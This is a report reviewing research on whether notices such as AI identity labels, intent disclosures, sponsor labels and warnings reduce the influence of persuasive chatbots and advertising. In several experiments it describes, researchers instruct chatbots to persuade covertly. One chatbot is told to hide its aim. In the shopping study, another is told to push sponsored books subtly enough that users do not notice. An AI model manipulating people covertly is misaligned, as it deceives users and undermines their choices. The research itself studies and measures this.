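# Does telling people that an AI influenced them reduce its influence?

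## Kinds of notice and how their effect on influence is measured

A disclosure is any notice that tells people something about who or what is trying to influence them, or how. The word "Advertisement" above a newspaper column is an old example. Newer disclosures identify chatbots as AI or label images and text as AI-generated. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. One hope behind such notices is that they will make people harder to sway.

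In a British experiment from July 2026, participants discussed a policy with an AI chatbot that argued for it with facts and figures. A prominent banner above and below the messages read "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot." By the end, participants' support for the policy had risen by an average of 13.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to the same chatbot without a banner, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026).

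As AI systems become better persuaders, it matters more whether that result is typical and whether other notices do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI systems, human persuaders or both. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions. In a test with real money, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to Save the Children. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, so these figures describe influence without disclosure. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no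 longer detectable.

### What a notice reveals, and when

Suppose a bus company runs a chatbot that campaigns for a new bus lane. Five quite different notices could all be true of it.

| Kind of notice | Possible wording on the bus-lane chatbot |
|---|---|
| Identity label | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| Provenance record | "Text generated on 3 March by model M from company C. Street photo altered with AI." |
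| Sponsor or interest | "Paid for by Riverside Buses." |
| Intent disclosure | "This chatbot has instructions to make you support the bus lane." |
| General warning | "AI systems can be biased, and people can prompt them to persuade." |

An identity label gives the least information. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) distinguishes several ways to provide one: labels in the interface, tools that detect or verify AI content, and the model's own answer when a user asks what it is. A provenance record gives more information, including where content came from and which parts an AI produced. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes a draft European code that encourages records of the AI system, its provider, the time of generation and, for altered content, the type of alteration. A reader can have all of this information, correct and complete, and still not know who wanted the text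 written. Only a sponsor notice provides that, and readers must still work out what the sponsor wants.

Unlike a general warning, an intent disclosure shows people which way the AI will try to move them. In another arm of their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) stated that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. That is true of every chatbot on every topic, so it gives readers a reason to be cautious but doesn't show them in which direction to correct their views.

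Real notices do not always fit one row of the table. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) sorts labels by purpose instead. Process-based labels explain how an image was made, harm-based labels flag that it may mislead, and some of the labels tested did both. A banner tested in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". This is more specific than a general warning, but it doesn't mention anyone's intention, and the direction of the bias depends on what the user already thinks.

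Notices also differ in timing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, then a banner throughout it. A notice at either point gives people the chance to argue back while they read. A debriefing tells people afterwards that they were influenced and how. Undoing the influence is harder by then, because people have already formed a view or made a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants learned of a shopping chatbot's persuasive intent after they had picked a product. Learning this produced drops of only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and participants largely stood by their choices.

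### How an experiment isolates the effect of a notice

Researchers hold the message constant and vary only the notice. Participants first give their view on a question, usually on a slider from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns each person to a notice or to none. They all read the same text or talk to the same chatbot, then answer the question again. The attitude shift is the change between the two answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so if their shifts differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the notice. A live chatbot might argue differently if it had information about the notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept that information off the server that ran theirs.

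The measured effect of a label also depends on the comparison group. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, told some readers that an AI had written a policy message, told others that a human expert had, and told a third group nothing. They argue that the third group is the right baseline for judging a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. Even without a label, however, 31% of that group guessed that an AI had written the message.

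A simple ratio then expresses how much a notice achieves:

share of influence removed = 1 − (shift with disclosure ÷ shift without disclosure)

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the shift was 12.6 points without notice, 6.3 points with the intent disclosure, and 13.1 points with the identity banner. The share of the shift removed was half for the intent disclosure (1 − 6.3/12.6) and about −0.04 for the identity banner (1 − 13.1/12.6). A slightly negative share is best read as no reduction.

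Two things can distort the ratio. First, part of a before-and-after shift is not persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against each participant's starting position unless that position was near the middle, so some of this drift would look like persuasion. They warn that their raw shifts are not clean causal estimates, although the comparison between warned and unwarned people is a clean estimate. To correct for drift, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a control group a chat about a neutral topic and counted only movement beyond that group's. If 2 points of each shift above (12.6 and 6.3) were drift, the true share removed would be 1 − 4.3/10.6, or 59%.

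The second is that a percentage reduction doesn't show how large the original shift was. Halving a one-point shift removes only half a point. The result also depends on how studies are averaged. Orchinik and Rand computed a percentage for each topic and type of appeal, pooled them, and found that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%. Pooling raw points instead gives a reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average shift in the control groups. The two calculations presumably weight the topics differently. Both are legitimate, but the pooled percentage makes the warnings look more effective, so it helps to report the points too.

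### Trust is one outcome and influence is another

Studies of disclosure measure at least six things: whether people noticed the disclosure, how much they trust the source, how accurate they think the message is, what attitude they end up with, what they choose, and how good the choice is. In public debate, people often cite findings about one of these as if they were about another.

Studies usually test whether people noticed a label by asking them afterwards what they saw, but 29.5% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who had seen no AI label remembered one. Drawing on research into how people work with machines, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a source, from reliance, which is something a person does. How accurate people judge a message to be is also not a measure of its influence. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research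 in which ratings of a political message's quality did not necessarily match its persuasiveness.

People's choices don't always match their attitudes either, so some researchers record both. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants rated their confidence in a group of experts on a 0–100 scale and also approved or rejected a budget that the experts had recommended. The assistant argued that the budget was too high, and the researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice. They could count these switches without judging whether the budget was in fact too high. Fewer studies measure the quality of decisions, probably because that requires such a judgment.

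An invented example shows how a label can lower trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence. Two groups talk to the bus-lane chatbot, and both start with average support of 40. The group without a label ends at 52 and rates its trust in the chatbot at 70. The group with a label also ends at 52 but rates its trust at 55. Trust is 15 points lower with the label, but the share of influence removed is zero. This can happen because someone who distrusts the chatbot may still be persuaded by its claim that the lane would take ten minutes off the ride to the hospital.

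A notice can lower people's trust in an AI without measurably reducing its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. A banner about unearned agreement lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but had no significant effect on how far people thought themselves in the right or on their willingness to make amends. An older experiment, *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, found that naming an AI as the author made the author seem less competent but did not make people less willing to follow the advice. Orchinik and Rand's warnings, by contrast, weakened the chatbot's influence without significantly changing trust in generative AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), notices that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics lowered both people's opinion of the chatbot and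 their stated intention to rely on it, but their opinion fell more. A survey showing that labels make people trust AI less is therefore not enough to show that labels protect them from its influence.

### What a null result can establish

Many experiments on identity labels report "no significant effect", which readers tend to mistake for proof that the label does nothing. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if the true effect were zero. A small or noisy study will often produce such a result even when the label works.

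An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, which sets a bound on each side of zero. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects at or below the lower bound and the other to reject effects at or above the upper bound. If both tests reject, they conclude that the true effect is close enough to zero for practical purposes. With the usual 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between the bounds.

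Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their equivalence bounds at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data. The difference between the banner group and the group with no notice, adjusted for starting views, was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the banner's effect was practically equivalent to zero. The data still cannot rule out a reduction of up to 1.97 points, about 16% of the original shift.

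Gallegos and colleagues ran no such test, and they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect, which could still matter across a whole electorate. But their interval for the difference between the AI label and no label, from −1.73 to 1.96 points, is about as narrow as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, so the two null results deserve similar weight.

The evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues is less conclusive than their title suggests. They decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Under the banner about unearned agreement, people's sense of being in the right fell by 0.08, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. Because that interval includes both zero and reductions larger than 0.15, the result is what Lakens calls undetermined.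 The most severe warning they tested is unlikely to have made people meaningfully more willing to make amends, since the interval for that effect extends only to an improvement of 0.09.

### Why less influence is not always better

This report has so far counted a smaller shift as a success, which is right only if the influence was unwelcome. A chatbot also influences people when it talks them out of a false belief about vaccines or helps them quit smoking. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this distinction, influence is undue when it relies on false claims, hidden omissions or flattery, and useful when it brings people closer to what accurate information supports, though one conversation can contain both.

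Research on misinformation ran into the same problem earlier. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend judging a warning by discernment, meaning average belief in true content minus average belief in false content. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false headlines from 40 to 30, and belief in true ones from 70 to 60. Researchers who showed people only false headlines would conclude that the warning worked. But discernment stays at 30, so people have become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. Guay and colleagues add that a warning like this can do more harm than good, because most news that people see is true.

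AI persuasion carries the same risk, because people seem to do little to separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A notice that makes people yield less would then lead them to reject good information along with bad. Experiments on contested policies cannot show which they rejected, because these policies have no known correct answer. If the shift in opinion on a bus lane falls from 12.6 points to 6.3, people may have seen through a slanted case or dismissed sound evidence. To find out, researchers need tasks in which they know beforehand when the AI is right.

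## What a warned person must do to correct for influence

Learning that an AI wrote a message does not by itself undo the message's effect. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described the difficulty in 1994, using the term "mental contamination" for cases in which mental processing that people are unaware of or cannot control leads to judgments, feelings or actions they do not want. In one of their examples, a partner in a firm argues against hiring an applicant, then wonders whether his race affected her opinion. She cannot find out by looking inward, and even if she decides that it did, she doesn't know how much to raise her opinion of him.

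*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions for avoiding a contaminated judgment. People must be aware of the influence, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

To be aware of influence, people must recognise that their own view may have moved, not just that the source is an AI. Only those who already think of AI as slanted will infer this from an identity label. A general warning makes the possibility explicit. An intent disclosure is more specific because it describes an attempt to persuade this reader on this topic, but it cannot show that the attempt succeeded.

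A notice may make people want to correct for the influence if it reveals something they resent, such as a sponsor with money at stake or an instruction to hide an aim. But someone who already supports a bus lane may welcome influence in its favor, and someone in a hurry may not care.

Readers can infer the direction of the bias from sponsor notices and intent disclosures, but none of the usual notices gives its size. To estimate the size, readers would need something like a track record ("this chatbot's estimates have run 40% too high") or an independent figure to compare with the claim.

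Of the things people need to correct for influence, notices help least with the ability to adjust, which takes time, attention and some knowledge of the subject. An early notice does leave people more time.

Because correction can fail at any of these points, results vary widely. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), review studies in which researchers warned people about a bias. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

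### How large the discount should be

A simple model of advice-taking shows why direction and size matter:

final estimate = w × (advice − discount) + (1 − w) × own view

Here w is the weight a person gives the advice, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she adopts it). The discount is the amount she subtracts to allow for the source's bias. Suppose the bus-lane chatbot claims that the lane would save ten minutes on the ride to the hospital, when an honest estimate would be six. A resident had guessed three minutes, and she gives the advice and her own guess equal weight (w = 0.5). With honest advice, she would have estimated 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 minutes, so a perfect correction should bring her to the same estimate.

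| Correction | Discount (minutes) | Final estimate (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 2 too high |
| Too little | 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 | 1 too high |
| Exact | 4 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 0 |
| Too much | 8 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 2 too low |

The error equals w × (bias − discount), so a correction helps only if the discount lies between zero and twice the bias. At exactly twice the bias, the resident's error is as large as if she had made no correction. Her estimate also falls below her original guess of three minutes, although honest evidence would have raised it above three. Yet this correction looks better than the exact one if we measure the share of influence removed. The chatbot moved her estimate up by 3.5 minutes without a correction and down by 0.5 with the excessive one, so the share removed is 114%, compared with 57% for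 the exact correction.

An identity label such as "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't help her choose the discount, because it applies equally to the bus company's chatbot that estimates ten minutes, a car-park owner's chatbot that estimates two, and a neutral one that gives the correct six. She would need to subtract four minutes from the first estimate, add four to the second, and leave the third unchanged. If she subtracts four minutes from every AI estimate, she will be right about the first and wrong about the other two.

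She could lower w instead, but that moves her towards her own guess whether or not that brings her closer to the target. With w at 0.25 and no discount, she ends at 4.75 minutes, close to the target. A neighbour who had guessed 12 minutes should end at 9, but he ends at 11 without any correction and at 11.5, even further from the target, with w lowered to 0.25. Lowering w also reduces the benefit of good advice. If the chatbot had given the honest figure, the resident would end at 3.75 instead of 4.5.

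Disclosure can also change how much a person should discount advice. Some human advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, so a discount that was large enough before the disclosure may be too small afterwards.

### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

When a notice doesn't give the direction or size of a bias, people rely on their own theory of it. This is the central idea of the flexible correction model, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) explains that a person must look for possible biases, find one, form a theory of its direction and size, and adjust her judgment according to that theory. If she overestimates the bias, she corrects too much. If there was no bias, her correction creates one, and if she has the direction wrong, she makes the bias worse.

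Petty and his co-authors tested this on 120 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech proposing that final-year students have to pass general exams before graduating. In an interview beforehand, the speaker had either praised Ohio State over a rival university or insulted it. After the speech, half the students read an instruction not to let anything else, such as their opinion of the speaker, affect their ratings.

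Without the instruction, students tended to favour the policy more when the likable speaker proposed it (0.18 against −0.35 in standardised units, a gap just short of statistical significance). With the instruction, they favoured it slightly more when the disliked speaker proposed it (0.23 against −0.07). Most of the change came from students who had read the disliked speaker and apparently adjusted heavily for their dislike. They do not seem to have read the arguments more critically, because the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones did not depend on the instruction.

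In a second experiment, some participants thought about the message so carefully that the speaker's likability didn't affect them. When the researchers told participants like these to correct for it anyway, the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the likable one. Similarly, putting a bias warning on a balanced chatbot could distort its users' judgments.

People can overcorrect even when they know exactly which influence to remove. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which participants compared two job candidates, each with two positive letters of recommendation. One candidate also had a negative letter, which participants later learned was irrelevant. They should then have rated the two equally, but they preferred the candidate with the discredited letter. Judges ask jurors to make a similar correction when they tell them to disregard something. Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000),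 in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*, apply the model to such instructions and argue that jurors, too, rely on their own theories of how they have been influenced.

Experience with salespeople and advertisers is one source of these theories. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. They don't have to resist it to cope with it. A woman shopping for a bicycle may want to hear the sales pitch, and she allows for its influence because she knows what sales pitches are like. Similarly, the label "Advertisement" can suggest the direction and rough size of the influence, because readers expect the text to praise the product and leave out its faults. "AI-generated" probably suggests less, because AI systems write for every side and people have had only a few years to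 learn what to expect from them.

Friestad and Wright also point out that consumers use selling attempts to refine two attitudes, one towards the product and one towards the marketer. This may be why some notices lower trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence. Much of the later research also concerns commerce. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025), Isaac and Calder describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. It is less clear how well that knowledge carries over to a chatbot that sells nothing.

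### When forewarning works

Despite these difficulties, warnings often do reduce persuasion. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. Across 17 studies, warned participants agreed with the message less afterwards than unwarned participants did (d = −0.38, interval −0.48 to −0.28). Here, d is the difference between the two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation.

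The warnings reduced the messages' effect but did not eliminate it. In seven studies, warned people still ended up 0.21 closer to the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message. Adding the warnings' effect to this figure implies that unwarned people moved by about 0.59 and that warnings removed roughly two thirds of this. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from partly different studies. Fukada's 1986 experiment included both comparison groups, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 39%. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an intent disclosure halved an AI chatbot's effect, a reduction between these two estimates.

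Warnings reduced agreement much more when people had a personal stake in the topic. Six experiments compared topics that mattered to people immediately with topics that did not, mostly by telling students that a university policy would start either soon or years later. The reduction was 0.92 when the stakes were high and 0.01 when they were low.

People also needed a chance to think. When a distracting task came between the warning and the message, the warning had no significant effect. When researchers asked people to write down their thoughts in that interval, resistance was stronger (−0.64). On topics people cared about, a delay of two to ten minutes also increased resistance by 0.34.

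Two experiments that Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977 show how strong the effect can be when these conditions are all met. They gave participants the topic and position of a coming message and had them list their thoughts before it arrived. Participants tended to list arguments against the message and for their own views. They finished further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message (d = −0.74 and −0.75). The samples were small, with 120 people in one comparison and 45 in the other. Someone who glances at a label while chatting about a minor question is more like the participants in the experiments where warnings did little.

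When researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had already moved towards the message's position (d = 0.37). The shift was larger when they expected to hear from an expert (0.71) and nearly disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message (0.08). Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance so that they would not feel gullible when the message later persuaded them. A study that measured attitudes only before the message would find that the warning backfired, although people who went on to receive the message usually resisted it.

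People may also resist because of reactance, a concept the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold a view may cling to it more firmly, without considering the arguments. In the formula, reactance is a discount whose size depends on how threatened a person feels, so she may discount honest and dishonest advice alike.

If reactance were the main cause, warning people of an intent to persuade should produce more resistance than warning them only of the topic and position. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference after the message (−0.45 for intent alone, −0.42 for topic and position). They leave the question open because few of the original researchers measured how the warnings made people feel. Fukada did, and found that people warned of persuasive intent worried more about manipulation.

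A warning of intent worked without stating a direction, probably because the messages argued openly for one side, so people learned the direction as soon as they started reading or listening. A chatbot that persuades by quietly leaving out information would not give them that clue.

Resisting a message did not necessarily make people's views more accurate, either. Wood and Quinn did not find that a warning's effect depended significantly on the strength of the message's arguments, so warned people may have resisted good arguments about as much as bad ones. The experiments also covered only messages that opposed people's existing views, so they provide little evidence about someone who asks an AI about a subject on which she has no opinion to defend.

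### Why people warned about anchoring are still pulled

Warnings have worked less well against anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. All of them had said they knew little about the subject. Those who had seen no other number guessed 219 on average. The others first copied down a large ID number, and most of them were also warned in writing that a number in one's head can affect later answers, and asked not to let this happen.

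Before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors, some groups of students read a correct warning that large numbers push estimates up. Their average estimates were still between 487 and 539, more than twice the 219 of the group without an anchor. Another group read an incorrect warning that large numbers push estimates down, and averaged 641. The difference suggests that students adjusted in the direction the warning implied but did not know how far to adjust. The late-warning group gave first estimates averaging 745, then read the warning and had a chance to revise. They lowered their estimates, but not by enough, and the ID number still influenced every group that had seen it, warned or not.

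Motivation to be accurate did not help either. In an experiment with 58 students, the researchers offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer, but the prize did not reduce the anchor's effect. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable, however, were unaffected by the random number they had drawn when they estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations.

The contrast with forewarning likely arises because a persuasive message contains arguments, and people can answer an argument without estimating how far it has moved them. A number copied from a slip of paper contains no argument, so people can only guess how much to adjust their estimates. This explanation fits the methods that do reduce anchoring, which, according to *Magic of Figures*, include giving people good arguments against the anchor and asking them to find such arguments themselves.

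AI can influence people through arguments or through anchoring. A resident can dispute a chatbot's argument that buses deserve priority over cars. But if she knows nothing about traffic, its claim that bus priority saves ten minutes may work more like an anchor, pulling her own estimate toward that figure. A warning alone would leave her guessing how much to discount it.

### Seeing bias in others but not in oneself

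Even a clear and correct warning fails if readers think it applies to other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. The researchers then asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates, in case students at a famous university simply felt superior to the average American. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than other travellers there.

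Vanity doesn't fully explain the pattern. The second class did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or over-optimistic planning. People notice these failings in themselves, at the time or once the deadline has passed, but most biases give them nothing to notice. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias, although bias mostly works outside awareness, and they assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that those who disagree are biased.

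Explaining a bias to people does not reliably make them recognize it in themselves. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have produced such ratings, but still insisted that their own were accurate and objective. A chatbot user can likewise accept that AI sways people without thinking to correct her own view for its influence.

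The students in the anchoring experiment reacted in much the same way. The warnings changed how strongly they thought the ID number affected other people, but not how strongly they thought it affected themselves. Those who reported that it had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365 doctors, compared with 219 from students who had never seen the number.

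## Advertising labels, from sponsored articles to shopping chatbots

People cannot correct for an influence if they miss the notice about it or misunderstand it. Research on advertising shows how often both happen. Researchers have had plenty of labels to study because lawmakers have long required advertisers to identify themselves. In the US, for example, the Communications Act of 1934, as amended, requires broadcasters to tell audiences when someone has paid for what they are hearing.

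A "Sponsored" label can weaken an advertisement only if readers complete four steps, and some readers fail at each one. They have to notice the label, recognise the content as advertising, recall what they know about advertisers' aims and tactics (their persuasion knowledge), and use that knowledge to resist the message.

### How many people a label reaches

*Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviews studies that asked people afterwards whether they remembered a label. For an advertorial, an advertisement made to look like a magazine article, 29% did. For labels about brands placed in television programmes and films, between 16% and 76% did, depending on the study. Some news stations broadcast promotional videos supplied by outside companies. In two studies of labels identifying the source of such videos, 19% and 47% of viewers remembered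 the label.

People can see a label and then forget it, so one team tracked viewers' eyes during a police series rather than relying on their memory. The share of viewers who looked at the label ranged from 8% to 94%, depending on which of three types they saw. Another study found that viewers remembered a label better when it appeared in the middle or at the end of a programme than at the start, and worse when they were absorbed in the programme. People may therefore be most likely to miss the label on content that holds their attention best.

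Advertisements are even harder to recognise when they imitate the articles around them, a format known as native advertising. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed people advertisements written as online news articles and varied the labels' wording and position. In their first experiment, only 17 of 242 people (7%) identified the article as advertising. In a second, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17% did, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

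In *Some official evidence that many readers can't tell native ads from editorial*, Wang (2016) reports that readers were seven times more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label used terms such as "advertising" or "sponsored content". According to *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), vaguer wording, such as "presented by" followed by a company's name, works less well than "sponsored". But Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which many people who noticed the word "sponsored" did not understand that it meant paid advertising.

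Labels also drew more attention in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top, and more readers then recognised the advertisement. Most publishers nevertheless put them at the top, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*. Publishers and advertisers have little reason to make labels conspicuous. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) examined the advertorials that open when readers click on ads on news sites, and found that these pages still do not disclose their purpose prominently.

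These percentages come from different studies, so multiplying them would not give the share of readers who complete every step. But they may help explain why a label can fail even when nobody disputes its wording. In one study that Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe, a label in a lifestyle programme affected viewers' use of persuasion knowledge only if they remembered seeing it. This fits the idea that people must notice a label before it can affect them, but those who remember labels may already be warier of advertising.

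### How much labels change people's responses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers covering 57 separate datasets. Each compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not. It reports effects as correlations (r), which are positive when a label raised an outcome and negative when the label lowered it. The last column of the table converts them roughly into standard deviations (d), assuming groups of equal size.

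| Outcome | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise support the brand | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 |

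Labels raised recognition of advertising by about half a standard deviation but lowered brand attitudes by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they had no clear effect on what people intended to buy. The forewarnings that Wood and Quinn studied reduced agreement by 0.38 standard deviations, almost twice the labels' effect on brand attitudes. One likely reason is that researchers made sure people received the warnings, whereas many people overlook labels.

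Clearer wording mainly improved understanding. Labels containing the word "advertising" raised recognition about twice as much as other labels did (r = 0.42 against 0.20). Labels that mentioned persuasive intent improved understanding of that intent more than twice as much as other labels did (0.45 against 0.20). Neither wording made the drop in brand attitudes significantly larger. Labels with the word "advertising" were also associated with almost no change in credibility (0.01, against −0.15 for other labels), perhaps because readers appreciate an advertiser being open.

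Timing made more difference to attitudes. Labels that appeared after the content lowered brand attitudes by 0.35, compared with 0.05 for labels that appeared before or during it. A late label may work better because people read it just before they rate the brand and can adjust their answer. If so, late labels would be less useful outside an experiment, where nobody asks for a rating and many readers leave before the end. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the timing.

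Labels barely helped children and adolescents recognise advertising (an effect of 0.02, against 0.30 for adults). The labels' effect on brand attitudes was smaller in more recent studies. If people respond less to labels as they get used to them, the first experiments on AI labels may overstate the labels' effect after a few years.

### Why a label can make a brand easier to remember

A label can help the advertiser by drawing attention to the brand. In the eye-tracking study of the police series, viewers who paid more attention to a notice at the start also paid more attention to the brands that appeared later.

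Eisend and colleagues used a path model to separate this effect from resistance. The model estimates the strength of the link between each step and the next, and multiplying the links along a route gives that route's contribution. Labels raised recognition of advertising (0.255), and people who recognised advertising recalled the brand better (0.278), so this route raised recall by about 0.07 (0.255 × 0.278). Recognising the advertising did not make people like the brand less unless they also understood the persuasive intent. The direct route through understanding lowered brand attitudes by about 0.03 (0.182 × −0.188).

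Someone who notices the word "Sponsored" but thinks no further may therefore remember the brand better and like it just as much. But the evidence on memory is mixed. Across 12 datasets, labels had an average effect of 0.10 on recall, which was not significant. Their effect on later recognition of the brand name was 0.29, but that estimate came from only four datasets.

Labels that named the brand raised recall much more than labels that did not (0.32 against −0.04). This is a problem for sponsor notices such as "Paid for by Riverside Buses", which repeat the company's name.

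### A "Sponsored" label on a persuasive chatbot

A shopping chatbot can adapt its pitch to what a customer has just told it, which an article or a television programme cannot do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested whether labels still help. They asked 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

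The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Someone unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used a search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

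One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed the other three to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these came with no warning or label. Another came with a warning that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. They also told the last one to be subtle enough that users would not notice the persuasion.

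| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of $1, before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

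The conversation format made little difference by itself, but the instruction to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. With labels and a warning, that share was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 12.6 points lower to 1.1 points higher).

Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion added 34.4 points without labels and 28.7 points with them, so the labels removed an estimated 17% of the influence. The interval includes both no reduction and a reduction of a little over a third. The experiment therefore cannot show that the labels were useless, but they are unlikely to have removed half of the chatbot's influence.

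The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of about ten points. They would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group, about three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.7 points. They tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so differences between the two months' recruits could have made the labels' effect look smaller or larger than it was.

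Even with labels and a warning, most people said they had noticed no bias. Among those who did notice it, on average 87% of the books they said the chatbot favoured were sponsored. The researchers also calculated an overall accuracy score, counting everyone who reported no bias as zero. This score was 35.1% with labels, 17.9% without them and 9.5% for the subtle chatbot.

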